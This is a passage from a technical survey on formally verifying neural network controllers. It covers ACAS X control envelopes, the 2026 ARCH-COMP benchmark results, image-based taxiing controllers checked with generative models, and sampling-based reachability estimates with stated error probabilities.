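Bak and Tran also tested how well random simulation would find the failures under their own assumptions. They drew starting states uniformly and ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters. Batches averaged 17 near collisions when both aircraft were at the same altitude, but only 0.07 when the aircraft were approaching each other's altitude, so about 93% of batches in the second case would contain none. Among the 150 million encounters at the same altitude, no failure had an ownship faster than 452 feet per second, although the backward search found a failure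 at 882 feet per second.

### Manoeuvring intruders and machine-checked proofs

Later work relaxed the assumption that the intruder flies straight. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, model the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. They prove that, from certain regions, the ownship's pilot always has a manoeuvre that prevents a near collision, whatever the intruder does within set limits. The limits are needed because no strategy can guarantee escape from a strictly more manoeuvrable aircraft.

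Safe regions can also help during flight. Jeannin and colleagues discussed with the developers a scheme in which the system would check each advisory against the regions and replace any that failed. Such a rule, which lists the permitted actions in each state, is called a control envelope. Any controller that stays within the envelope is safe, so engineers can improve or retrain the controller without repeating the proof.

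Hellwig and colleagues compute control envelopes with zonotopes and then prove them correct in KeYmaera X, KeYmaera's successor. They add the proof because reachability tools round numbers and run complex code that nobody has formally verified. They look for a set S and an envelope such that, from any state in S, every permitted action brings the system back into S by the next sampling instant, keeps it among the safe states until then, and respects the limits of the actuators. Repeating the argument at each sampling instant proves safety for all time, although the state may briefly leave S between instants.

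KeYmaera X proves the error bounds of a Taylor model for one sampling period, which leaves the task of showing that one zonotope lies inside another. General algorithms for real arithmetic are too slow for zonotopes with ten or twenty generators. Let the inner zonotope have centre c and the generators in the columns of G, and the outer one centre b and generators H. Containment follows if a matrix Γ and a vector β satisfy

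HΓ = G,  Hβ = b − c

and, in each row of Γ and β together, the absolute values sum to at most 1. Suppose the outer zonotope is the square with corners (±1, ±1), and the inner one has centre (0.1, 0) and generators (0.5, 0.3) and (0.2, −0.4). H is then the identity matrix, so Γ = G and β = (−0.1, 0). The row sums are 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.8 and 0.3 + 0.4 + 0 = 0.7, which proves containment.

An ordinary linear program can find Γ and β quickly, but the values contain rounding errors. Hellwig and colleagues prove a version of the theorem that tolerates small errors if the row sums leave enough margin. KeYmaera X then only has to check a few matrix operations in exact fractions, and the proof doesn't depend on the program that found the numbers. The team tried the pipeline on a double integrator and a jet engine model, each with two state variables. In both cases they checked the final containment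 by looking at a plot, although they could have proved it formally with their theorem.

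## Twelve benchmark problems: what verification tools achieved in 2026

The pendulum and the quadrotor come from the neural network category of ARCH-COMP, a yearly comparison described by Sasaki and colleagues. The category ran for the eighth time in 2026, with four tools and twelve closed-loop problems. All the tools ran on the same 64-core server, so their running times are comparable, apart from differences between programming languages. The organisers do not rank the tools. Developers tune their tools' settings for each problem, so the results reflect expert use and may be better than what the tools achieve on a new problem.

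CORA analyses both the plant and the network with polynomial zonotopes. JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network. CROWN-Reach, from the University of Illinois, combines CROWN's linear bounds on the network with Flow*'s Taylor models of the plant. It can process many pieces of the initial set in parallel. immrax, from Georgia Tech, also uses CROWN and encloses the states in intervals or polytopes, but it supports only continuous feedback.

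| Problem | State variables | Hidden layers | Horizon | Control steps | Width of the initial set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 5 × 20 | 5 s | 50 | 20 and 1 in position, 0.2 in speed |
| TORA (cart with a rotating weight) | 4 | 3 × 100 or 3 × 20 | 20 s or 5 s | 20 or 10 | 0.1, or 0.02 to 0.03 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 1 × 500 | 10 s | 50 | 0.05 in position, 0.01 in heading and speed |
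| VerticalCAS | 3, plus the last advisory | nine networks of 5 × 20 | 10 s | 10 | 4 feet in height |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 2 × 25 | 1 s | 20 | 0.175 and 0.2 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 2 × 25 | 1 s or 0.4 s | 20 | 0.3 in all four |
| Airplane | 12 | 100, 100 and 20 | 2 s | 20 | 1 in six variables |
| Attitude control | 6 | 3 × 64 | 3 s | 30 | 0.01 in all six |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 3 × 64 | 5 s | 50 | 0.8 in six variables |
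| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 × 256 | 40 s | 40 | 36 in position, 0.56 in velocity |
| Navigation | 4 | 2 × 64 | 6 s | 30 | 0.2 in position |
| Cart-pole | 4 | – | 10 s | 500 | 0.2 or 0.1 |

None of the networks has more than a thousand neurons, and many of the initial sets are tiny. The unicycle, a simple model of a car, starts about 10.5 units from its goal. Its initial set is a square of positions 0.05 units wide, with a range of 0.01 radians in heading and 0.01 in speed. Covering a square one unit wide, with every heading and a speed range of one unit, would take about 25 million sets of that size. At JuliaReach's 7 seconds per set, verifying them all would take more than five years, even if the controller reached the goal from every start.

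### Verdicts and running times

The table below gives the results of the three tools that analysed sample-and-hold control. Where a tool divided the initial set evenly or by a fixed scheme, the table also gives the number of pieces.

| Problem | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| TORA, ReLU controller | proved, 9.0 s | proved, 2.9 s (12 pieces) | proved, 66 s (240 pieces) |
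| Unicycle | proved, 8.0 s | proved, 10.5 s | proved, 7.1 s (21 pieces) |
| Single pendulum | proved, 4.1 s | proved, 0.6 s | proved, 4.1 s (12 pieces) |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | unknown, 5.6 s | proved, 67 s (225 pieces) | proved, 825 s (72 pieces) |
| Double pendulum, more robust controller | falsified, 5.6 s | falsified, 1.2 s | falsified, 0.4 s |
| Airplane | falsified, 6.8 s | falsified, 6.1 s | falsified, 1.9 s |
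| Attitude control | proved, 5.2 s | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 7.2 s |
| Quadrotor | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s (1,024 pieces) | unknown, 9.5 s |
| Spacecraft docking | unknown, 95 s | no result | unknown, 7.5 s |
| Navigation, standard controller | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s (640 pieces) | not proved |
| Navigation, robust controller | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s (25 pieces) | proved, 7.6 s |
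| Cart-pole | proved for a smaller initial set, 227 s | unknown, 6.5 s | no result |

All three tools also verified TORA's two smaller controllers. Docking and the cart-pole are the only problems in the table that no tool solved for the full initial set.

For the airplane, JuliaReach found a violation within seven control periods by starting from only the top corner of the large initial set. For the double pendulum, the "more robust" controller fails and the "less robust" one passes, but they have different requirements. The more robust controller must keep all four variables between −1.5 and 1.5 for 0.4 seconds, while the other must keep them within the wider range of −1.7 to 2 for a full second.

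Some problems require the system to reach a goal, so the whole enclosure must lie inside the goal set. The unicycle arrives just before its ten-second deadline. An enclosure of the last time interval also contains earlier states, some of which may still be outside the goal. JuliaReach therefore evaluates its Taylor model at exactly ten seconds, which gives a tighter set.

### Spacecraft docking

In the docking problem, a spacecraft approaches another one and must obey a speed limit that depends on the distance between them:

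speed ≤ 0.2 + 0.002054 × distance

Both position coordinates start between 70 and 106, and both velocity components between −0.28 and 0.28. The closest start, at (70, 70), is 99 units from the origin, where the speed limit is 0.403. The highest starting speed is 0.28√2 = 0.396, only 0.007 below that limit, so an enclosure that overestimates this speed by 2% cannot prove that the spacecraft obeys the limit.

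JuliaReach could prove the requirement when the velocity range was halved, which reduces the initial set to a quarter of its volume. The highest starting speed is then 0.198, about half the limit at the closest point.

Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the nonlinear speed limit, the only requirement of its kind in the comparison. That can't fully explain CORA's result, because the reachable set it computes "explodes over time" although the simulations look stable, and the requirement doesn't affect the size of that set. The controller probably contributes, since CORA has to approximate 512 tanh neurons over a wide range of positions at each of 40 control steps.

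### How many pieces, and where to cut

For the less robust double-pendulum controller, CROWN-Reach divided each angle's range into five parts and each angular velocity's into three, giving 225 pieces (5 × 5 × 3 × 3). JuliaReach used 72 pieces (2 × 2 × 3 × 6) but took about twelve times as long, with a much stricter numerical tolerance than it used for most other problems. The number of pieces is therefore a poor guide to the total running time. CORA returned "unknown" in less than six seconds and might have succeeded if it had split the set.

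The quadrotor shows how much the set representation can matter. CORA proved the requirement about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach, which needed 1,024 pieces. It split each of the three position ranges into eight parts and one of the three velocity ranges into two. Since position affects this drone's motion only through the controller, splitting the position ranges helps only by tightening the bounds on the network. The choice of splits therefore suggests that the network was CROWN-Reach's main source of error.

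JuliaReach could prove the quadrotor's requirement only for a cube 0.008 wide, with a trillionth of the initial set's volume. If it could not verify any larger piece, covering the whole initial set would take a trillion proofs, or some 300,000 years on one processor at about ten seconds per proof.

Evenly dividing the initial set also wastes effort on pieces that were already easy to verify. *Closing the Loop* proposes a more selective method, CLIPPER, which works on a single graph of all the control steps, including both the network and the plant. When the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER can split the range of a state variable at any time step, or split a ReLU neuron into its active and inactive cases. Each split creates two smaller problems, and the original requirement holds if it holds in both. CLIPPER can therefore split where the error arises, and it processes many subproblems at once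 on a graphics processor.

### Five hundred control steps

The cart-pole controller has to balance a pole on a moving cart. From eight to ten seconds after the start, the cart's position, the pole's angle and its angular velocity must all stay within 0.001 of zero. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so the tool has to pass the enclosure through the network 500 times. If the enclosure grew 1% wider relative to the true set at each step, it would end up 145 times as wide as the true set.

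CORA verified the cart-pole after its developers reduced every side of the initial set to 40% of its length, leaving 0.4⁴ = 2.6% of the original volume. Covering the original set with boxes no larger than this one would require three along each side, or 81 in total. If each took 227 seconds, as this one did, verifying them all would take about five hours, which is practical. But the verified box is at the centre, where the pole starts closest to balance, so boxes near the edges may take longer.

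### Training controllers on sets

The navigation problem compares two networks of the same size that steer a robot around an obstacle to a goal. One learned through ordinary reinforcement learning, by trial and error from a numerical reward, and the other through set-based training. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first, using repeated splitting, and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. CROWN-Reach needed 640 pieces for the first and 25 for the second.

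*Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) describes the training method, which builds on an algorithm with two networks. The actor is the controller, and the critic estimates the total future reward of taking a given action in a given state. Ordinary training adjusts the actor to choose actions that the critic scores highly.

The set-based version makes four changes:

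1. It replaces each observed state s by a box that extends ε in every direction, to represent sensor error or an attack on the input.
2. It propagates the whole box through the actor as a zonotope, which encloses every action the actor might choose.
3. It applies the action at the centre of this zonotope to the simulated system, and records the reward and the next state.
4. It updates the actor to raise the critic's score at the centre and to shrink the zonotope.

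For a single action whose zonotope has generators g₁, …, g_p, the width is d = 2(|g₁| + … + |g_p|). The training penalty is proportional to

(1/ε) ln d

For a controller with one input, u = kx, an input error of up to ε produces a range of actions 2|k|ε wide, so lowering the penalty means lowering the gain |k|. The critic's score favours a larger gain if a smaller one makes the robot too slow to reach its goal. In a larger network, the penalty also includes the error that the zonotope enclosure adds at each layer, so training favours networks that are easier to bound as well as less sensitive to their inputs.

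One variant of the method penalises only the width of the actor's output. A second also propagates the set through the critic and penalises the width of the predicted reward. On the navigation task, ten training epochs took 2.4 seconds with ordinary training, 4.4 seconds with the first variant and 12.4 seconds with the second.

Wendl and colleagues could verify their controllers for input errors up to nine times as large as the other training methods allowed. One of these methods was adversarial training, which exposes the network to individual harmful perturbations. The resulting networks resisted the attacks used in training, but their guaranteed minimum reward over all permitted errors, computed with reachable sets, was no higher than that of ordinarily trained networks.

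CORA's developers designed the training method around zonotopes, but the networks it produces seem to suit other tools too. JuliaReach and NNV, a tool based on star sets, both verified the set-trained navigation controller but not the standard one, although NNV took 1,903 seconds.

CORA and CROWN-Reach both proved that the standard navigation controller also meets its requirement. Set-based training made the proof for this problem much faster but did not change the result. It can also make a controller overly cautious. On a drone that moves only vertically, the variant that penalises only the actor withstood the largest input errors but reached the goal later. The training provides no guarantee, so each finished controller still needs a proof.

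### When the controller acts

For the single pendulum under continuous feedback, immrax found a violation that starts from the top corner of the initial set, where the angle is 1.175 and the angular velocity is 0.2. From there, the beam does not get back below one radian by time 0.5, although the other three tools proved that it does under sample-and-hold.

A controller without delay can do worse than one that holds each action for a short time. Consider a system x' = u with the controller u = −x, which starts at 1 and must be below 0.6 at time 0.5. With continuous feedback, the state falls to e^(−0.5) = 0.607 and misses the target. If each action is held for 0.05 time units, the state falls by 5% in each period and reaches 0.95¹⁰ = 0.599, which meets the target. The held action is slightly stronger than continuous feedback because it is based on the larger state at the start of the period.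 The pendulum may benefit in the same way as it swings back. Longer delays are harmful. In this example, a holding period above 2 makes the state overshoot zero by more each time.

The benchmarks also have discrete-time versions, which replace the differential equation by

x(k+1) = x(k) + f(x(k)) Δt

CLIPPER uses this kind of model, which can also change whether the pendulum is found safe. Suppose the beam starts at the same corner and has a constant acceleration of −2.2. Its exact angle at time 0.5 is 1 radian, but ten steps of the discrete formula give 1.0275. The difference is larger than the 0.025 by which the organisers had to reduce the range of starting angles to make the pendulum safe. The engineer therefore has to verify a model with the same timing as the real controller.

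Sasaki and colleagues give attitude control as a second problem where continuous feedback changes the verification result. They list a violation for immrax in their table but report a proof in the text, so the example is not reliable evidence.

### VerticalCAS and the pilot's response

VerticalCAS is a simplified neural network version of the vertical collision-avoidance system ACAS X. The intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the ownship, which is descending towards it. The two aircraft must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically at each of the next ten one-second steps. After most advisories, the pilot may choose among several accelerations. The tools covered only the cases where the pilot always picks the middle value or always picks the one that brings the aircraft closest together.

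At an initial descent rate of 19.5 feet per second, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved the requirement both for pilots who choose the middle acceleration and for pilots who choose the worst one. At 22.5, they proved it for the middle acceleration and found a violation for the worst. At 25.5 and 28.5, they found violations for both. JuliaReach analysed only the middle acceleration and got the same results.

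A short calculation shows why the result changes at 22.5 feet per second. If the intruder starts 129 feet below and the networks immediately issue a climb advisory, the middle acceleration, 9.39 ft/s², gives gaps of 111.2, 102.8 and 103.8 feet after each of the first three seconds. The weakest permitted acceleration, 8.05 ft/s², gives gaps of 110.5, 100.1 and 97.7 feet, which breaks the requirement.

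The requirement ignores horizontal distance, so a violation is not necessarily a near mid-air collision. The analysis covers 10 seconds, starting 25 seconds before the aircraft would lose their horizontal separation. The proofs for the "worst" pilot may also not cover the most dangerous sequence of accelerations. That pilot chooses the most dangerous acceleration each second, but a different choice might lead the networks to issue worse advice later.

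### Progress since 2022

Earlier editions of the comparison used many of the same problems. *ARCH-COMP22 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2022) gives results that each team obtained on its own computer. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues, 2025) covers the same twelve problems as the 2026 comparison, run on the same server.

| Problem and tool | 2022 | 2025 | 2026 |
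|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, CORA | 3,943 s | 30 s | 33 s |
| TORA with ReLU controller, JuliaReach | 34 min | 232 s | 66 s |
| Unicycle, JuliaReach | 93 s | 16 s | 7 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller, JuliaReach | different requirement | 2,399 s | 825 s |

CORA's time on the quadrotor fell 130-fold between 2022 and 2025, more than a faster computer alone could achieve. Between 2025 and 2026 the verdicts hardly changed, and the main improvement was in JuliaReach's speed. Its developers had rewritten their Taylor model libraries, partly because changes to the Julia compiler had slowed down the old code. JuliaReach still became slower on attitude control, from 5.7 to 7.2 seconds, and on the inconclusive docking attempt, from 4.5 to 7.5 seconds.

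Some verdicts changed from "falsified" to "proved" because the organisers changed the problems, so these changes are not evidence of better tools. In 2022 the single pendulum's starting angle could be as large as 1.2, and all four participating tools found that the pendulum violated the requirement. The organisers later lowered the maximum to 1.175, which made a proof possible. They also widened the permitted range for the less robust double-pendulum controller from between −1 and 1.7 to between −1.7 and 2.

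Docking was added in 2022 and is still unsolved, but JuliaReach can now prove more of it. In 2022 it could prove the property only for positions between 87 and 89 and velocities within 0.01 of zero, about 0.0004% of the initial set's volume. By 2025 it could do so for 25% of the volume, and this was unchanged in 2026.

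## An aircraft taxiing by camera: verifying a controller that sees images

The controllers in the 2026 comparison receive the state as a list of numbers. Many machines must instead estimate their state from camera images, and no equation gives the images a state can produce, since the same stretch of runway looks different at noon, at dusk and in rain. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced the camera with a neural network that generates images, and tested this approach on an aircraft that steers itself along a runway.

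### From image to steering angle

The aircraft, a Cessna 208B Grand Caravan, taxis at v = 5 metres per second with a camera on its right wing. Its state consists of its distance p from the centreline, in metres, and its heading error θ, the angle between its nose and the centreline. A neural network estimates both from an image, and a fixed rule converts the estimates p̂ and θ̂ into a steering angle:

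φ = −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂

With angles in degrees and L = 5 metres between the front and back wheels, the aircraft then moves according to

p' = v sin θ,  θ' = (v/L) tan φ

If the aircraft is 5 metres off the centreline and pointing straight ahead, a correct estimate gives a steering angle of −3.7 degrees, which turns the nose towards the centreline at 3.7 degrees per second.

The rule tolerates modest errors. If the network always overestimates p by one metre, the aircraft settles where p = −1, because the estimate there is zero. A constant heading error of one degree shifts the aircraft by 0.44/0.74 ≈ 0.6 metres. The runway's edges are 10 metres from the centreline, so a constant error would have to reach 10 metres in position or about 17 degrees in heading to make the aircraft settle at an edge. The verifier has to establish whether any image can cause errors that large, or smaller errors at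 a moment when they could still take the aircraft off the runway.

The system crops each image, converts it to greyscale and shrinks it to 8 by 16 pixels, which still leaves 128 inputs. Splitting each pixel's range in two would give 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) cells to check, and nearly all of them would contain only images that look nothing like a runway.

### A generator in place of the camera

Katz and colleagues used a conditional generative adversarial network, or cGAN. A generator network produces images for given states, a second network learns to distinguish them from real ones, and training the two against each other improves both. The generator takes p, θ and two latent variables, which are extra inputs that account for differences between images of the same state. These mainly represent the aircraft's position along the runway, which determines whether a centreline dash is in view.

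The training data were 10,000 images taken along one 200-metre stretch of runway in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. The first generator was too complex for most verifiers, so Katz and colleagues trained a simpler ReLU network, with four hidden layers of 256 units, to imitate it. A version trained adversarially instead produced only views between the dashes. The team narrowed each latent variable's range from ±1 to ±0.8 because the generator often produced unrealistic images near the limits.

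The generator's output has the same form as the controller's input, so the two join into a single network with four inputs. The analysis divides the states with p within ±11 metres and θ within ±30 degrees into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each 0.17 metres by 0.47 degrees, and proceeds in four steps:

1. For each cell, a network verifier bounds the steering angle over all states in the cell and all permitted latent values.
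2. The equations of motion turn those bounds into a box that contains every possible next state.
3. An arrow links the cell to each cell that the box overlaps.
4. Following the arrows forwards gives the reachable cells, and following them backwards from the runway's edges gives the cells that might lead off it.

The first property, that the aircraft stays on the runway, was proved for every starting position, provided the heading error was reasonably small. In the undecided cells, the aircraft starts near an edge, pointing outwards, and probably has no time to turn. The second property was that the aircraft moves towards the centre. From anywhere on the runway with a heading error of up to 10 degrees, the reachable set shrank within 16 seconds to a small region around the centreline and stayed there. Since that region is an invariant set, the proof covers all later times.

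### Tighter sets and their cost

The method bounds the steering angle separately from the state, then rounds each result outwards to whole cells. Both steps introduce error, which Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) reduced in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*. They used star sets to preserve the dependence between state and steering angle, and combined two control steps before rounding. The final region shrank from 661 cells to 240. With cells twice as wide in each direction, only the two-step version proved that the aircraft stays on the runway. But total computing time across all machines rose from 51 hours for single steps to 3,955 hours for double steps.

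Rounding causes more error when the controller acts often. Cai and colleagues also studied a car that brakes for a stopped vehicle, using images of 32 by 32 pixels and cells 0.6 metres long. A car moving at 0.3 metres per second covers only 0.015 metres in a control period of 0.05 seconds, but the single-step analysis marks the next cell as reachable. Because this repeats at every step, the analysis allows the car to cross 60 metres in about five seconds, and it couldn't prove any cell safe. Combining three steps proved 2,669 of the 10,000 cells safe. Simulations found failures in 3,463 others, leaving 3,868 undecided. When the controller acted every 0.2 seconds instead, only 348 cells remained undecided, although the car braked slightly worse.

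### Local linear models for continuous control

A group at Stony Brook University took the control rate to its limit. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, assumed that the taxiing aircraft adjusts its steering at every instant. Near each cell, they replaced the combined generator and controller with a linear model plus an error term:

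φ = ap + bθ + c + e, with e between e₁ and e₂

The model has to hold wherever the aircraft might go during one analysis step, not just in the starting cell. The method simulates random trajectories from the cell, draws a region around their start and end points, and enlarges it by a safety margin. It then fits a, b and c by linear regression, and takes e₁ and e₂ from the largest differences between the network and the linear model. CORA treats e as a disturbance and computes the reachable set. If that set leaves the region, the method enlarges the region and starts again.

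ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues tested the same two properties as Katz and colleagues. For the first, they compared continuous control with a fixed-rate version of their method:

| Control rate | Cells from which the aircraft stays on the runway, according to the analysis |
|---|---|
| 1 per second | 90% |
| 2 per second | 89% |
| 10 per second | 76% |
| 100 per second | 0% |
| Continuous | 84% |
| Continuous, error terms 10% larger | 83% |

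The drop to zero comes from rounding, as in the braking example, and is not evidence that faster control is dangerous. For the second property, the reachable set under continuous control converged to a small area around the centreline, but at higher fixed rates it kept growing.

The 84% is not fully proved, because the error terms come from samples of the network's output. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues used two network verifiers, α,β-CROWN and nnenum, to try to confirm them. For about 80% of the cells, the tools timed out or crashed. Most of the remaining checks succeeded, but a few found outputs about 5% beyond the bounds, so the researchers also tried larger error terms. They report no total running time, but they allowed α,β-CROWN up to 12 hours per cell. At 12 hours each, the roughly 13,000 unconfirmed cells would take one machine 18 years. Even if every error term were confirmed, the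 result would apply only to continuous steering.

### What the generator leaves out

The images in these proofs all come from a generator trained on one stretch of one simulated runway. Katz and colleagues left other weather, other times of day and sensor noise to future work. They measured how well the generator covered its own training data by searching for the closest image it could produce to each training image. A distance of 1 means turning one white pixel black, or changing all 128 pixels by about 9%. Most training images had a close match, but a small distance in pixels doesn't guarantee a small change in steering. Earlier work had found sequences of bounded noise that could make a taxiing network steer off the runway.

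Lighting alone can make a large difference. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, examined TaxiNet, a larger network that Boeing developed for the same task. It classified the heading correctly in 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones. They fed the error rates into a probabilistic model in which the aircraft most likely started on the centreline, pointing straight ahead. Over 40 steps, the worst-case probability of straying too far was 3% in bright light and 55% in the dark. Pooling all the images gave 31%, which describes neither condition well. These figures are estimates from recorded images and don't guarantee anything about a particular image, but they show that a proof for bright images would provide little assurance about taxiing in the dark.

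### Newer models of the camera

Latent variables without a physical meaning also make the sets larger. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) removed them in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, so that each state produces exactly one image. They trained the model to reproduce the parts of the image that affect the controller, and penalised any difference between the actions the controller chose on real and generated images. On four tasks, the bounds on the safety margin were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a cGAN.

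Bounding the generator and controller still caused 36% to 62% of the excess for boxes of starting states 1% as wide as the initial set, and 83% to 96% for boxes 10% as wide. Geng and colleagues therefore split boxes along the state variable that most changed the controller's actions over the whole run. On a cart-pole with four uncertain variables, this left 8% of the initial set undecided after 800 seconds, compared with 22% when they halved every range. However, the model that gives the narrower bounds has only one image per state, so it cannot represent a cloud passing over the runway, and the proof covers fewer conditions.

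Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, kept the latent variables but gave each a physical meaning, such as lighting. An engineer can then specify the conditions a proof covers by giving a range for each variable. The model reproduced unseen images of the taxiing and braking tasks more accurately than the earlier generators, with up to 130 times fewer parameters. The verifier lets conditions change independently at every step, so it also covers flickering light that may never occur.

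Akinwande and colleagues combined simulation, splitting, multi-step bounds and backward analysis. With the old braking generator, they settled every cell, including the 38% that Cai and colleagues had left undecided. With their own model and colour images, they settled more than 80% of the state space. That figure includes cells where the search found a collision, so a settled cell is not necessarily safe.

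Geometry can replace the learned generator when a scene is simple enough. Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, divide a picture into its moving parts. A two-link arm, for example, has one link that rotates about a fixed point and a second that rotates while following the end of the first. They bound every pixel by linear functions of these movements and recombine the parts. The bounds contain every image the simulator can draw, whereas a learned generator does not guarantee this. For colour images of 100 by 100 pixels, bounding the images took 4 to 26 seconds per time step, and the reachable sets were useful for several steps. The method needs a scene that separates into known parts, and Estornell and colleagues say real scenes would require further guarantees.

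In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026), Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry use the equations of a pinhole camera to compute the image of a flat object of known shape, such as a stop sign or a runway marking. They then train a network to estimate the camera's position and orientation with a guaranteed maximum error. The guarantee holds only if the whole object is in view and the real black-and-white image differs from the computed one by at most a set amount of pixel noise. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) extends such bounds to more detailed scenes made of many small blurred blobs, called Gaussian splats, and encloses all the images visible from a continuous range of camera positions.

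### From modelled images to real ones

Let G(s, Z) be the set of images that the generator can produce in state s with latent values in Z. A proof covers every trajectory on which the controller receives an image from G(s, Z) at each step. It also applies to the real aircraft if the equations of motion are right and every real image taken in state s belongs to G(s, Z). Because images affect the aircraft only through the steering angle, the condition on images can be weakened to require only that the controller's steering angle for each real image lie within the range that the verifier computed for that state. This allows the generator to render grass inaccurately if the controller ignores grass.

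A verifier can't prove either condition, because nobody has a mathematical description of all real images. Engineers can only test them against recordings. In reachset conformance checking, as Althoff and colleagues describe it, a model passes if its reachable sets contain all the recorded behaviour of the real system. For the taxiing aircraft, an engineer would need the camera images and an independent measurement of the state. Suppose the aircraft is 5 metres from the centreline and pointing straight ahead, and the model predicts a heading between −4.5 and −3 degrees one second later. A recorded heading of −4 degrees passes, but −5 shows that the model is wrong, and the engineer has to widen its range of images or its error term. Either change makes the reachable sets grow, so the safety proof may fail.

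The set computation covers infinitely many states and images inside the model, but conformance checking uses a finite sample to test whether the model matches the runway, so the limits of sampling still apply. The rule of three can bound the probability that another run leaves the model's sets only if the recorded runs are independent, come from the same mix of conditions as that run, and were made after the last change to the model. Consecutive images are not independent, and a thousand frames from one sunny afternoon provide almost no evidence about fog.

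The same dependence affects a much broader proposal. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes proving AI systems safe using a world model that describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification relative to the model. The main objection is that a system proven safe could still cause harm if the world model is wrong. Even a flawless proof doesn't cover effects that the model omits, and the surroundings of a general-purpose AI system include people and institutions, which are far harder to model than a runway. Designers could allow for more uncertainty in the model, but as with the aircraft's error term, this makes safety harder to prove.

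## Estimating reachable sets with a stated probability of error

Some methods give a tighter or faster estimate but have a small, stated probability of being wrong. One kind simulates a system many times and draws a set around the simulated states. Another learns a function that separates safe states from unsafe ones, then checks it with simulations. The probabilities they report look alike but can refer to different things.

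### A padded hull of simulated states

Lew and Pavone (2020), in *Sampling-based Reachability Analysis*, estimate reachable sets by drawing random starting states, disturbances and unknown parameters, simulating each combination, and taking the convex hull of the simulated states at each time step. As the number of runs grows, this estimate converges to the convex hull of the true reachable set. But since every simulated state is reachable, the estimate always lies inside that hull, and after a finite number of runs it is usually too small.

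Lew, Janson and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple and Efficient Sampling-based Algorithm for General Reachability Analysis*, correct for this by extending the hull a distance ε in every direction. They call the padded version ε-RandUP. Their guarantee treats the whole simulation as one function f from inputs (the starting state and anything else that varies) to the final state. It has three conditions:

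- f has a known Lipschitz constant L.
- For every point on the boundary of the input set, each random draw has a probability of at least Λ of landing within ε/(2L) of it.
- Every point on the boundary of the reachable set comes from the boundary of the input set.

Let D be the number of balls of radius ε/(2L) needed to cover the boundary of the input set. After M independent runs, the padded hull contains the whole reachable set with a probability of at least

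1 − D(1 − Λ)^M

The proof uses the centres of the D balls. The probability that no sample lands within ε/(2L) of a particular centre is at most (1 − Λ)^M, so the probability that at least one centre has no sample that close is at most D(1 − Λ)^M. If every centre does have a sample that close, then every boundary input is within ε/L of a sample, because it is within ε/(2L) of a centre. Applying f to the boundary input and the sample gives outputs at most ε apart. The padding therefore covers the boundary of the reachable set, and a convex set that contains the boundary also contains the interior.

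### How many runs the cart needs

Lew and colleagues tested the method on the cart and ten-neuron controller that Everett and colleagues had used for Reach-LP. The position starts between 2.5 and 3 and the velocity between −0.25 and 0.25, so the initial set is a square with a perimeter of 2. With L = 1 and ε = 0.02, the balls have a radius of 0.01, and 101 of them are enough to cover the perimeter. A sample drawn uniformly from the perimeter lands within 0.01 of a given boundary point with a probability of at least 0.02/2 = 0.01. For a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁴, the formula requires

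101 × 0.99^M ≤ 10⁻⁴

which gives M = 1,376 runs. The 10⁻⁴ is the risk of drawing an unlucky batch of samples. If the batch is good, the set covers every starting state, including all those that nobody simulated.

The value of L is the weak point. Lew and colleagues set it to 1 because the controller stabilises the cart, but a stable system can still move trajectories apart for a while. For example, the linear control law u = −p − 1.5v brings the cart to rest at the origin in two steps, but the first step can increase the distance between two states by 25%. If L were 1.25, the same 1,376 runs would guarantee only that the failure probability is at most 0.2%, and if L were 2, at most 20%.

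Estimating L from samples can take far more runs than estimating the reachable set. The Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network is the steepest slope among its linear pieces. Lew and colleagues prove that random sampling finds this slope with high probability, but their proof requires at least one sample in every piece. If a network has 400,000 pieces (the rough bound for the pendulum's controller) and the smallest occupies a billionth of the input set, their bound gives about 22 billion samples for 99.99% confidence. Formal methods can bound L instead, and an engineer has to do this only once per controller.

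In the cart experiment, ε-RandUP with 1,000 samples was more accurate than Reach-LP, even when Reach-LP divided the initial set into 16 pieces. It was also much faster. Reach-LP's sets became looser with each step, but the sampled hulls did not. Accuracy was measured against another sampled hull, built from a million simulated runs, so the comparison does not test whether a rare trajectory lies outside all the sampled hulls.

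Lew and colleagues also used the method to steer a small robot that floats over a table and moves with gas thrusters. Its mass could be from 10 to 18 kilograms, and the tilt of the table added an unknown force of up to 0.015 newtons in each direction. The controller used 1,000 samples per plan and replanned ten times a second. The robot reached its goal safely with this controller, but hit an obstacle with one that ignored the uncertainty.

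### When the boundary is enough

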